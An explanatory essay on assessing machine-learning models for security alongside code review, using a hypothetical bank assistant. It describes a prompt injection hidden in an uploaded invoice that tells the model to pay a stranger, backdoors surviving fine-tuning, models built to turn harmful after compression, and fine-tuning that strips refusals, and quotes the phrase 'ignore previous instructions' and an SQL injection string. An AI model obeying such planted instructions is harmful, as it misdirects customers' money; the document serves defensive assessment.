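# Continuous Security Assessment of Machine-Learning Models Alongside Traditional Code

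## The parts of a machine-learning system and how software is checked

A security assessment is any structured attempt to find ways an attacker could make a system fail, leak information or misbehave. Continuous security assessment means checking a product for security flaws each time it changes and continuing to measure it while people use it. Software teams routinely run such checks on the source code that programmers write. Many products now also contain machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from data, and teams have often assessed those models only once, before release.

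Such models fall into two broad classes. Predictive models sort an input into a category or give it a number, such as a fraud score for a card payment. Generative models, such as the language models behind chatbots, produce text, images or other content. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies the known attacks on both. Predictive models still accounted for most industrial use when it was published. An agent is a program that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as sending an email or querying a database. Agents are now usually built around a language model.

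### How teams check code

In May 2021 a presidential order on cybersecurity gave NIST 60 days to recommend minimum standards for software testing. Black, Guttman and Okun (2021) set out eleven techniques in *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*. They meant the list as a minimum that developers should already have been meeting. Some techniques examine code without running it, and others run it.

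Code review is the examination of source code for flaws, by people or by automated analysis. Because human attention is limited, Black and colleagues suggest focusing it on short stretches of risky code, typically under 100 lines, and on specific questions, such as whether the program requires authorisation where it should and whether it checks what users type in.

Static analysis is automated code review. A scanner reads the code without running it and looks for patterns that often indicate a flaw. One such pattern is SQL injection, in which a program inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so that if the visitor types a command where a name belongs, the database runs it. A good scanner points to the file and line. Some warnings are false alarms, and scanners have difficulty detecting faulty authentication, poor access control and misuse of cryptography. Simpler tools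 search for passwords and encryption keys that programmers left in the code.

Programs also contain other people's code. Dependency scanning, or software composition analysis, lists the outside libraries in a product and looks each one up in databases of published vulnerabilities, such as NIST's National Vulnerability Database. Teams have to repeat the lookup even when the product hasn't changed, because someone may report a flaw in an old library at any time. The scanner will not identify a library that is missing from its database.

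Other checks require running the program. Developers write test cases with known right answers, and they keep the cases that exposed old bugs to catch those bugs if they return. Black and colleagues ask for tests that execute at least 80% of a program's statements, though they add that even very high coverage guarantees little. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs, many of them malformed, and watches for crashes. Dynamic application security testing (DAST) similarly tests a live web service by pressing buttons, submitting forms and looking for clues such as the name of an internal table in an error message. These tests produce few false alarms, since the program really did fail. Their weakness is that only the tiniest programs can be tested on every possible input.

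In a penetration test, people act as attackers and try to get past a system's defences with whatever tools and expertise they have, usually under agreed constraints. How often to test is a matter of choice. For example, one US standard for protecting sensitive government information, listed by Black and colleagues, requires penetration testing but lets each organisation set the frequency.

### How security moved into the pipeline

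Most of these checks existed before teams began running them continuously. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces that practice to DevOps, a movement Patrick Debois started in 2008. Developers wanted to release updates often, the operations staff who kept the systems running wanted stability, and the two groups worked separately. DevOps brought the two groups together and automated the steps between development and operations.

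In continuous integration, developers merge small changes into a shared copy of the code, and each change, called a commit, triggers an automatic build and a round of tests. In continuous delivery, automation packages the changes that pass for release. Some teams then release these changes without a further human decision, which is called continuous deployment. Engineers call the whole chain the pipeline, or CI/CD for short.

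The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) guide *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* describes how security lagged behind as releases sped up, while attackers began exploiting misconfigured cloud services and unvetted open-source packages. A security review at the end of the release cycle makes little sense when releases are continuous. Teams responded with DevSecOps, which puts static analysis, dependency scanning and policy checks into the pipeline and makes security part of every developer's job. Moving security work towards the start of the timeline is called "shifting left", and the argument for it is economic. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a NIST draft (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), states that the earlier a team deals with security, the less effort and money it takes to reach the same level of security.

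The practice is common, but the official guidance on it is unfinished. In March 2026, NIST (2026) released a "live document" that demonstrates the framework's practices in modern pipelines with commercial products. A later comment period on NIST's *DevSecOps Practices* ran until 9 November 2026.

### What a machine-learning system adds

Every machine-learning product contains ordinary code as well as less familiar parts. Some of the code trains the model. The serving code receives a request, passes it to the model and handles the output. All the checks above apply to both kinds of code.

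Training data are the examples a model learns from. A neural network's architecture is its layers and operations and how they connect. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training. They largely determine its behaviour, so two networks with the same architecture but different weights can do entirely different jobs. A model file stores the weights and sometimes also the architecture or executable instructions.

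The word "architecture" can cause confusion between security staff and data scientists because it has two meanings. Software engineers use it for the arrangement of services, databases and networks that make up a product, while data scientists use it for the arrangement of layers in a neural network. One OpenSSF guide uses it both ways, for a diagram of the whole pipeline and for the neural network layers in which an attacker might hide something. The simplest remedy is to keep "architecture" for the neural network and call the arrangement of services the "system design".

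Configuration means the settings around the model, and a small change to them can have a large effect. OpenSSF gives the example of a file that sets how much training data comes from each of two sources. An insider changes the split from 50/50 to 70/30 in favour of the less trustworthy source. Each record is still acceptable on its own, so the usual data validation may miss the change, and the next model is trained on worse data.

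Systems built on language models have further parts that act when the model is used. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message. Retrieved documents are texts that the serving code looks up and adds to the input for the model to use. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate both with a financial assistant. Its system prompt contains instructions to be helpful and concise. When a user asks about a company's income and then its cash flow, the software adds the company's results announcements to the conversation before the model answers. Tools are functions that the model can call through the serving code, such as a calculator or a payment service.

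The minimum standards for code do not cover most parts of a machine-learning system. Black and colleagues define software as executable programs and exclude configuration files. They list machine-learning and neural-network code, along with cryptography and safety-critical systems, among the kinds of software that need specialised testing, but do not say what that testing should be.

### MLOps, continuous training and MLSecOps

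MLOps (machine learning operations) is DevOps for products that contain models. OpenSSF defines it as the discipline that lets organisations develop, deploy and manage such systems at scale, and divides the work into nine stages, from planning and data engineering to serving and monitoring. Most of these stages have a close equivalent in ordinary software, but continuous training does not. Models lose accuracy as real-world conditions diverge from their training data, so a monitoring system detects the decline, and new data then trigger automatic retraining, validation and redeployment. The product can therefore change a great deal without a programmer editing any code.

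MLSecOps adds security to MLOps, as DevSecOps does to DevOps. It puts security measures into each of the nine stages and divides responsibility for them among machine-learning developers, security practitioners and operations teams. Zhang and colleagues call a very similar approach SecMLOps. One argument for MLSecOps is that the data scientists and machine-learning engineers who build a growing share of these products know much less about security, on average, than conventional software developers do. OpenSSF makes this claim, citing a 2024 survey on security education.

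### Six attacks

A few attacks come up often in model assessments. The definitions below follow Vassilev and colleagues, except that of a malicious model file, which is closer to ordinary malware.

- Data poisoning: the attacker controls part of the training data and so changes what the model learns.
- Backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger of the attacker's choosing.
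- Adversarial example: an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong.
- Model extraction: the attacker sends many queries and works out details of the architecture or weights from the answers.
- Malicious model file: a stored model that carries instructions which run on the computer that opens it.
- Prompt injection: text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions.

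The categories overlap. For example, an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning data or by tampering with the weights directly. Prompt injection is specific to models that take instructions in ordinary language. Vassilev and colleagues attribute it to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, and they compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection.

### A bank's support assistant

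An imaginary bank runs a support assistant for its customers. The assistant uses an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the weights for others to use. The bank downloaded the model and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) every week on recent support conversations. The assistant reads documents that customers upload, such as invoices and letters, and can call a payments tool that moves money.

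When a customer writes in, the serving code joins the system prompt, the uploaded document and the customer's question, and sends the result to the model. The model returns text. If that text has the form of a payment request, the serving code passes it to the payments tool. Otherwise, the customer sees it as a reply.

The bank has a respectable DevSecOps pipeline. Static analysis and dependency scanning run on every commit, a DAST tool tests the web service before each release, and outside specialists run a conventional penetration test on the website and its interfaces once a year. The table lists those checks alongside the parts of the assistant.

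| Part of the assistant | Do the bank's code checks examine it? |
|---|---|
| Serving code and training code | Yes, for ordinary programming flaws |
| Outside libraries | Yes, for published vulnerabilities |
| Payments tool | Yes as code; no as to whether the model should have called it |
| Configuration | Partly: exposed passwords and dangerous permissions, but not a poor choice of data sources |
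| System prompt | Partly: a reviewer may read it, but no check measures its effect |
| Model file | Hardly: typical scanner rules may miss an unsafe way of storing or loading a model |
| Architecture | No, when it arrives inside the downloaded file |
| Weights | No |
| Training conversations | No |
| Customers' documents | No: they arrive after release |

The "no" entries agree with OpenSSF's review of the standard open-source tools. The review found two widely used dependency checkers somewhat helpful for libraries but inadequate for weights, the origin of training data and resistance to adversarial inputs. Static scanners might catch a dangerous function call in a training script, but would not warn that the script fails to normalise its inputs. These findings rest on expert judgement about what the tools are built to look for, not on measured detection rates. The reasoning is still hard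 to dispute for weights, because a file of numbers contains no lines of code for a scanner to check.

An attacker could exploit the bank's system while every code check passes. For example, a customer uploads an invoice that contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to pay a stranger's account. The serving code extracts the text correctly, the model follows the instruction, and the payments tool carries out a well-formed request. No component has a bug of the kind the pipeline looks for. The model the bank downloaded may also have contained a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in a pre-trained model survived later fine-tuning, so the bank cannot count on its weekly training to remove one. They regard scanning of model files as useful against some supply-chain risks, but think that finding a poisoned model takes new methods.

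Code checks still help protect the bank a good deal here. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that designers treat the model as an untrusted component and limit the harm its output can do. If the payments tool blocks any transfer that the customer has not confirmed on a separate screen, the hidden instruction in the invoice can do much less harm. This block is ordinary code that a reviewer can read and test.

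The weekly fine-tuning is harder for the existing pipeline to accommodate because the pipeline's scans start when a programmer commits a change. If nobody commits a change that week, the bank's customers will be talking on Monday to a model whose new weights have not been checked.

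## How assessing a model differs from reviewing code

Running the bank's existing scans every Monday as well as at every commit would be enough to cover its weekly fine-tuning if assessing a model were the same as reviewing code. The argument for treating model assessment as a different activity has six premises. People can read code but not weights. A flaw in code usually has a location, while a model's failure involves many weights at once. A model can answer the same input differently on different occasions. Retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to affect. Nobody has fully specified what a model should do, and nobody can test more than a small fraction of its possible inputs. All six also apply to ordinary software to some extent, and some distinguish models from code more clearly than others.

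### Reading the logic and locating the fault

If a bank's payments tool refuses transfers above £1,000, a reviewer can find the line of code that sets this limit. The bank's language model has no such line for anything it does. It multiplies and adds billions of numbers, and a single weight means nothing by itself. OpenSSF concludes that security teams have to rely on indirect methods, such as attacking the model and observing the result. It also concludes that current explainability techniques have limited ability to reveal a backdoor. Researchers also try to inspect weights directly, with mixed success.

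Code review also misses flaws, even in code that anyone can read. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic, an AI developer, ran its model Claude Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 2026, the model had reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities. Experts, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the reports that the model had rated high or critical and found that 1,587 (90.6%) described real flaws. A reviewer can check for a particular flaw by reading the code, if someone thinks to look for it. But even an expert who is looking for a backdoor in a model usually can't tell whether one is there by reading the weights.

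The premise about location is weaker, because many software flaws have no obvious location either. A scanner's warning points to a file and a line, whereas no single weight is at fault when a fraud model approves a stolen card. But in an interview with Zorz (2026), *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, Peter Stöckli of GitHub describes authorisation flaws as inconsistencies in which one entry point to a program lacks an access check that similar entry points have. Attackers also chain several minor weaknesses together. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys pointed out at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026) that a single entry in the program's catalogue, the main public list of software flaws, may not reveal the actual attack path. Even so, an engineer who understands such a flaw can point to a place where new code would stop it. Nobody can do that inside a set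 of weights, although it is often possible in the code around them.

### Repeating a failure and repairing it

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software running it normally picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. A model given the same invoice twice may therefore produce a harmless summary the first time and a payment request the second.

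Variation in output for the same input does not reliably distinguish models from code. Engineers can make a language model's output repeatable by always taking the most probable token, as long as the hardware and software process the request in the same way. Most predictive models have no random step, so the same card payment gets the same fraud score each time. Conventional programs can also behave inconsistently, because some bugs appear only when two processes run with particular timing.

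Turning off random token selection makes a test's result repeatable for one exact text, but a slightly different text may still produce a different result. If the live service chooses tokens at random, the test also runs on a configuration that no customer uses.

The difference is clearer for repairs. A programmer who corrects the payment limit changes one line and can list the functions that depend on it, while fine-tuning changes weights that every task shares. If the bank trains its assistant to ignore instructions in invoices, the assistant might also start ignoring payment deadlines, which are a kind of instruction. For this reason, OpenSSF advises teams to treat every training run as a possible source of new vulnerabilities.

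Code repairs also go wrong. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the CVE Program's forum that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no human modification, which implies that a fifth did. Anderson's *Collapsing the Security Review Cycle* describes the standard audit as including a separate stage for reviewing fixes. But a reviewer can trace which parts of a program a code change affects and concentrate on those. Nobody can yet trace the effects of a change in a model's weights with similar confidence, so the team has to retest every behaviour it cares about.

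### Knowing what to test and when to stop

A tester can check whether the customer confirmed a payment, but it is harder to say what the assistant should do with an invoice that reads "please settle by Friday". It could mention the date, offer to schedule a payment or prepare one, and the bank's instruction to be helpful does not specify which. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, define a flaw in an AI system as conditions that allow the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy". Including implicit policies leaves much to the tester's judgment. Vendors' rules for outside researchers also require judgment. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) quotes the travel company Skyscanner describing some reported issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models".

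Programs, like models, rarely have complete specifications, and reviewers disagree about what the developers intended. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test by the company Echo in which three language models reviewed the same code. In a JavaScript package with more than 350 million monthly downloads, one model rated an issue critical, another rated it high, and the third classified it as documented behaviour. After testing, the rating dropped to low. GitHub's auditors deal with this problem by working out what a program is for before they look for flaws. A function that runs any command it receives may be the main purpose of a library, and is a vulnerability only where the developers didn't intend it.

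For code, someone can settle such a dispute once and write the decision into a test. For a model, even after someone decides how it should behave, such as "do what the customer asks and ignore instructions in the document", a person, a fixed rule or another model must still judge whether each reply complies. Any of these judges can be wrong.

The last premise concerns code coverage, for which Black and colleagues set a target of 80%. That target is useless for a typical neural network because a single request executes nearly all of the code that computes the output. Covering the possible inputs is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different twenty-token messages.

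A program with a text box accepts as many strings as a language model, and nobody tests them all, but a reviewer can reason about every input to the program at once. If the code sends a customer's text to the database separately from the command, the reviewer can know without testing that the database will treat any text as data. Researchers can prove for some predictive models that very small changes to an input will not alter the result, but nothing comparable exists for a large language model reading arbitrary documents. This is probably the most important difference between assessing a model and reviewing code, and it arises because a reviewer can reason about all inputs only when the logic is readable.

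### Ordinary bugs in machine-learning products

A sceptic could say that these differences hardly matter in practice, because most flaws in machine-learning products are ordinary bugs in the software that loads and serves the models. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, examined 854 machine-learning code repositories. The most frequent vulnerabilities were of types much older than today's machine learning: denial of service, poor input validation and buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it.

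Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of language-model agents to sort about 128,000 published vulnerabilities from 2021 to 2025. About 1.05% were conventional flaws in AI supply chains, and 0.52% involved attacks on the AI itself. It is therefore a mistake for a team to neglect its model server to focus on backdoors.

However, the catalogue Maugeri sorted mostly excludes misbehaving models by policy, so a low count is to be expected however often attacks on models succeed. These figures are therefore not evidence that such attacks are rare. They support keeping all the code checks but do not show that those checks are enough.

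### Language models as code reviewers

Language models now do a growing share of code review, which makes it less distinct from model assessment because a model's findings about code are also probabilistic.

The results are impressive but uneven. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, was less impressed. According to SecurityWeek, the model's analysis of curl's 178,000 lines produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Three were known, documented issues, one was a bug with no security effect, and one was a real flaw of low severity. Other AI tools had already found 200 to 300 issues in curl, so there may have been little left to find. Stenberg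 still writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that AI analysers are significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional ones were.

It is harder to measure what language models miss, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program. Anderson, whose firm Sigma Prime audits Ethereum software, estimates that they still miss about 20% of critical bugs. Finding those bugs takes manual review, which accounts for about 60% of the audit time. This is one practitioner's estimate, and Sigma Prime sells manual review.

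The Echo test gives indirect evidence. Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 examined three established open-source projects with the same instructions and validation process. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Only one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and 100 were found by just one. Each model therefore missed most of what the other two found between them, and there were probably more issues that all three missed. GLM-5.3 cost about $22 to run, against $303 for Mythos, yet it found valid issues that Mythos did not, so price was a poor guide to what a model would add.

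The same model can also produce different findings each time it reviews the same code. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Tal, Kloos and colleagues had five configurations of Claude models, older than today's, review ten small JavaScript programs five times each. Of the 158 findings that Snyk's own static analyser also reports, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the other 161 findings, 80 appeared in only one run. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans with the small model GPT-5 mini produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared every time and 55 only once. Nearly all the variation came from the model classifying the same piece of code as a bug in one scan and a false alarm in another.

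A model can give the same answer on every run and still be wrong. In one of Snyk's test programs, all 25 model runs reported SQL injection in a function that only prints the database command and returns an empty list, so there was nothing to inject into. In another, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk's analyser had missed and that Tal and colleagues think is probably real. The analyser was better at listing every instance of a repeated flaw, while a model tended to report a few examples and stop. Each tool found things the other missed, but the scores cannot show which is more accurate, because Snyk sells the analyser and used its findings as the answer key.

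People therefore still have to check the results. Echo sent the 55 issues that models rated high or critical to automated testing, which confirmed 31 at high severity. At GitHub, a researcher validates each report before sending it and includes a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the flaw. Stöckli credits this practice and help with repairs for maintainers fixing 95% of what the team reports.

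Reviewing code with a language model resembles assessing a model only up to the proof of concept. Chance may determine whether a language model notices an SQL injection on a given day. Once it does, a person can write an input that demonstrates the flaw every time, and no further test needs a language model. When the model itself is being assessed, chance still affects testing after a flaw is found.

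### Two injection flaws in the bank's assistant

Suppose the bank's assistant has two flaws. Customers can ask it for their past payments to a company, and the serving code builds the database command by joining pieces of text:

`"SELECT * FROM payments WHERE payee = '" + name + "'"`

A customer who enters `x' OR '1'='1` as the company's name makes the condition true for every row and receives every customer's payment records. The other flaw is the prompt injection from the previous section, in which an uploaded invoice contains hidden instructions for the model to pay a stranger. In this version, the payments tool does not require the customer's confirmation.

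Static analysis can find the database flaw without running the code, because it can trace the customer's text into the command. A design review might reveal that the same prompt includes untrusted documents and a payments tool, but testers have to run the model to learn whether it follows the hidden text. They therefore upload invoices with many different hidden instructions and check for payment requests.

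**Reproducing problems.** The database input works on every attempt, but the invoice might work on only 6 out of 40. At that rate, an engineer who tries it once has an 85% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and after five tries the chance is still 44% (0.85 to the fifth power). A "could not reproduce" report means very little without the number of attempts, and deciding how many are enough is a statistical question.

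To record the database flaw, the bank needs the file, the line, the version of the code and the input. For the invoice, it needs the document itself, the version of the weights, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the tools available, the number of attempts and successes, and the rule for counting a success. Existing reporting systems ask for much less. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve of them and consulted 49 experts. Developers said that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

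A parameterised query, which sends user input to the database separately from the command, prevents SQL injection for every possible input. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, although Vassilev and colleagues compare the two flaws. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. He agrees that the flaws look alike but argues that the likeness leads developers to expect a complete fix. A parameterised query works by enforcing a distinction the database already makes between commands and data. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

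Marking the invoice as data, or training the model to prioritize the bank's instructions, makes an attack less likely to work. A filter for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" does little, since an attacker can rephrase them endlessly. David C puts more weight on ordinary code that limits what the model can do, and recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. If the bank applied this rule strictly, the assistant would lose the payments tool as soon as it opened an invoice. The bank would then be safe from this attack but could no longer offer to pay invoices, and customers may be uploading them for that purpose.

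The separate confirmation screen is a compromise that keeps the service available. The hidden text might still lead the assistant to describe the stranger's account as the supplier's, and the customer might then approve the payment.

To retest the malicious company name, the testers make it a permanent automated test, which either passes or fails. For the prompt injection, they run the original invoice and reworded versions of it many times and compare the success rate with the earlier one. Even if 40 attempts all failed, the injection could still succeed on rare occasions. They also check that the assistant still reads legitimate invoices correctly. The result applies only to the weights they tested, which the bank will replace within the week.

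Some auditors already supply tests for both code and models. According to Trail of Bits' *AI/ML Security*, in every engagement the firm gives the client static-analysis rules written for the client's serving code and a set of automated attacks to keep running on the model. The firm also retests the client's fixes.

### Public identifiers for model flaws

The dependency scanners described earlier work because known flaws have names. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each flaw in a particular product its own identifier. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) names general types of flaw, such as SQL injection. If the bank's database flaw were in a published library, it would be a routine candidate for a CVE identifier.

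A prompt-injection flaw can also get an entry in a vulnerability database when it affects a product with version numbers. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a flaw in the software-development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The entry gives the affected releases, such as those from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, so an administrator knows which version to install. It also cites CWE-1427, a weakness type for text that reaches a language model without adequate safeguards, which MITRE added to its *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024) after the security firm Praetorian submitted it.

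Flaws in the model itself fit poorly into the CVE system. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes assigning an identifier only if the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users fix it. Nearly every model is open to adversarial examples and extraction, so on this view an entry for each would only repeat what is already well known. NVIDIA allows one possible exception for a deliberately poisoned model, because the backdoor is in a particular file that users can identify and stop using.

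Official practice is close to this. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE identifiers mainly to flaws in software it distributes and generally not to flaws on its own servers. It excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and hallucinations. In October 2025, a working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models. Zafran's *No CVE No Problem*, a vendor's article, reports the working group's early view that a prompt injection that only gets past a filter should generally not qualify for an identifier, but one that exposes personal data could.

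NVIDIA's argument is sound for flaws that all models share equally, but models often differ in how susceptible they are. An older release of an open-weight model may obey hidden instructions far more often than the next release, and the bank would want to know that before downloading the older one. A CVE entry marks a version as affected or not affected, and has no natural place for a result like "15% of attempts under these conditions". That is a good reason not to force such findings into CVE, but they still need to be recorded somewhere.

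The alternatives are still limited. The AI Vulnerability Database gives AI flaws their own identifiers, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023. Longpre and colleagues found reporting forms with 7 to 53 fields and categories that do not translate from one system to another. The weakness types also need improvement. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026), a study of applications that act on a model's verdicts, found that one existing type, "incorrect authorization", covers both programs that skip a required model check and programs that let a model approve what a person should have approved. The study replaced the existing types with 17 of its own.

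The bank's dependency scanner can warn it on the day someone publishes a flaw in one of its libraries, but the scanner will probably have no entry to find if someone discovers a wording that makes the bank's downloaded model obey almost any invoice.

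## When an assessment must be repeated

Once someone discovers such a wording, the bank's latest test of its assistant is out of date, even if nothing at the bank has changed. The testers reported accurately on the invoices they tried, but attackers now have a more effective one. A team therefore needs a cadence, a rule for when to repeat an assessment.

### Four cadences

- Point-in-time assessment: testers examine a system once, and their result holds for the version and conditions they examined.
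- Periodic assessment: a team repeats the assessment on a fixed schedule, such as once a year.
- Event-triggered assessment: an assessment runs whenever a listed change occurs, such as new weights or a new prompt.
- Continuous assessment: automated checks run at every change, and the team also keeps measuring the deployed system.

The word "continuous" causes most of the confusion. In *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues (2011) defined continuous monitoring for NIST as "maintaining ongoing awareness of information security, vulnerabilities, and threats" to support decisions about risk. They explain in a footnote that "continuous" means often enough for those decisions, and that data is always collected at discrete intervals. A monthly check could therefore count as continuous where risks change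 slowly. For a model that changes every week, keeping the word for the stricter combination in the list is more useful.

*Real-Time AI Security Monitoring* (2026), an article by Kovrr, which sells such software, distinguishes three activities that vendors sell under one name: intercepting prompts and responses, watching for unusual behaviour, and rerunning a set of attacks on a schedule. According to Kovrr, most products do one of these well but are described as doing all three. The difference matters to buyers because a filter that blocks suspicious prompts protects a system without measuring how the model would have responded to them.

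If the bank sends its assistant the same 500 malicious invoices every night, it is running a periodic assessment with a short period. If the test runs on a saved copy of the model with random token selection turned off, the results will be the same every night, so the bank will learn almost nothing after the first. Testing the live assistant is more useful because it can reveal that someone edited the system prompt or that a provider replaced the model without announcing it. Neither test can reveal an attack that someone invented after the bank wrote the invoices. The nightly run could be part of a continuous assessment, but the bank would also need to run checks at each change and measure what people send to the assistant.

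The bank's code scans run when certain events occur, but the weekly fine-tuning is not one of those events. If every change in weights triggered a test, a fraud model that adjusts its weights after every payment would be tested thousands of times a day. The team would have to test it at intervals instead, or whenever the weights had changed by a set amount.

### Why a result expires

A result can become outdated because the system changed, because its inputs or surroundings changed, or because attackers learned something new. The old result is still true of the version and attacks that the testers examined, but it is weaker evidence about the system that customers are using today.

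Changes to the system are the easiest to notice, but their size is a poor guide to their effect. NIST (2026) warns, in a draft outline of security controls for predictive models, that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. For example, changing one line of a system prompt may greatly change how an assistant behaves.

A model's surroundings can change while the model stays the same. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that connects models from different vendors. One model estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds, which are tighter for high-risk patients. The vendor of the risk model then recalibrates it on more recent patients, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The alarm model is unchanged,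 but the scores it receives now mean something different, so it may perform worse. The vendors had assessed their own products but not the combination.

Something similar could happen at the bank if programmers install a better text-extraction library that also reads words inside images. The model will start to receive hidden instructions that the old library missed, even though its weights and prompt haven't changed. The test invoices may not include any images.

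When attackers learn something new, no event inside the organisation triggers a test. A team has to follow outside news of attacks, or repeat its tests on a schedule in case it misses news of an attack. In 2011, Dempsey and colleagues recommended that organisations monitor the related controls more often, temporarily or permanently, after a new attack on a technology they use.

A penetration test of a web application can go out of date even if nobody changes the application, because someone may report a flaw in an old library on any day. Dependency scanners repeat their lookups for this reason. Kovrr therefore overstates the difference between web applications and AI when it argues that a penetration test of a web application stays broadly valid until someone changes the application, while an assessment of an AI system starts expiring immediately.

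Kovrr gives three reasons for the faster expiry, and two are good. Providers revise models on their own schedule, and systems that retrieve documents take part of their behaviour from a collection that keeps changing, usually faster than the model does. The third reason is that a model can answer the same input differently each time. This makes a result imprecise from the start, but the imprecision doesn't grow with time, and the team can reduce it the same day by doing more runs.

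### What fine-tuning does to resistance

The bank fine-tunes its model every week, so it needs to know how far last week's test results apply to this week's weights. Several experiments suggest that it should not rely on the old results.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning models on popular, harmless datasets also weakened their refusals, though by less.

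In *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment* (2024), Robust Intelligence, a security company that Cisco later bought, compared Meta's Llama 2 chat model with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for medicine, finance and law. Nobody had trained these versions to produce harmful responses, but they were over 22 times as likely as the original to do so and more than three times as susceptible to jailbreaks.

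Training can also make a model more resistant to prompt injection. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained models on prompts containing an injected instruction, each paired with one answer that obeyed the instruction and one that ignored it, so that the models would prefer the answer that ignored it. Various prompt injections, including some much more sophisticated than those in the training examples, then succeeded less than 10% of the time.

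The effect therefore depends on the training data. The bank's data are ordinary conversations in which the assistant helps customers, so they resemble the harmless datasets much more than SecAlign's examples. That is a reason to expect some loss of resistance, but the size of the loss is unknown. All of these experiments used models that are now old. The experiments that found a loss measured whether a model refuses harmful requests. The bank is more worried about whether its model obeys instructions in an invoice, and a model that has become less likely to refuse harmful requests might still resist those instructions.

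Backdoors can survive fine-tuning, so in the worst case a week's training could weaken the model's defences and leave in place a backdoor the bank doesn't know about.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose the bank accepts each weekly version as long as its attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, rises by no more than one percentage point over the previous version's. A model that starts at 2% could reach 54% after a year without ever failing the check. Comparing each version with a fixed reference, such as the last version that people audited thoroughly, avoids this.

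### Which changes restart which checks

Rerunning every check after every change would waste much of a team's effort. The table lists the checks a team should rerun after each change in a system like the bank's. Attack tests are attempts to make the model misbehave, and task tests check that it still does its normal work.

| Change | Checks to restart | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New weights from an outside source | Scan of the model file, inspection of architecture and weights, all attack tests, task tests | Results for the old model may not hold for the new one |
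| Fine-tuning | Review of the new training data, scan of the new file, inspection of weights, all attack tests, task tests | Every task shares the altered weights |
| Compression | Scan of the new file, inspection of weights, attack and task tests on the compressed version | Customers will use the compressed weights |
| System prompt | Attack tests, task tests | The model file is the same, so earlier scans of it still hold |
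| New tool, or new permissions for an old one | Code review of the tool, review of its permissions, injection tests that try to misuse it | An instruction that the model already obeyed may now do more harm |
| Retrieved data | Review of who can write to the source, injection tests through that source | Attackers may have a new way to reach the model |
| Provider update | All attack tests, task tests | The customer usually has no file to scan |
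| Newly published attack | The new attack and variations on it, against every model in use | Earlier results for other attacks still hold |

Some of these triggers, such as compression, are easy to overlook. Compression means storing each weight with fewer digits, or removing some weights, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A team might regard this as packaging, test only the original and release the compressed copy. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) built models that appeared harmless at full precision but became harmful after compression by widely used methods.

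A new tool is a different case because the model's responses may not change. Before the bank added the payments tool, an assistant that obeyed a hidden instruction could only write a misleading reply, but afterwards it could move money. A test that scores the model's text without connecting the tools would give both versions the same mark.

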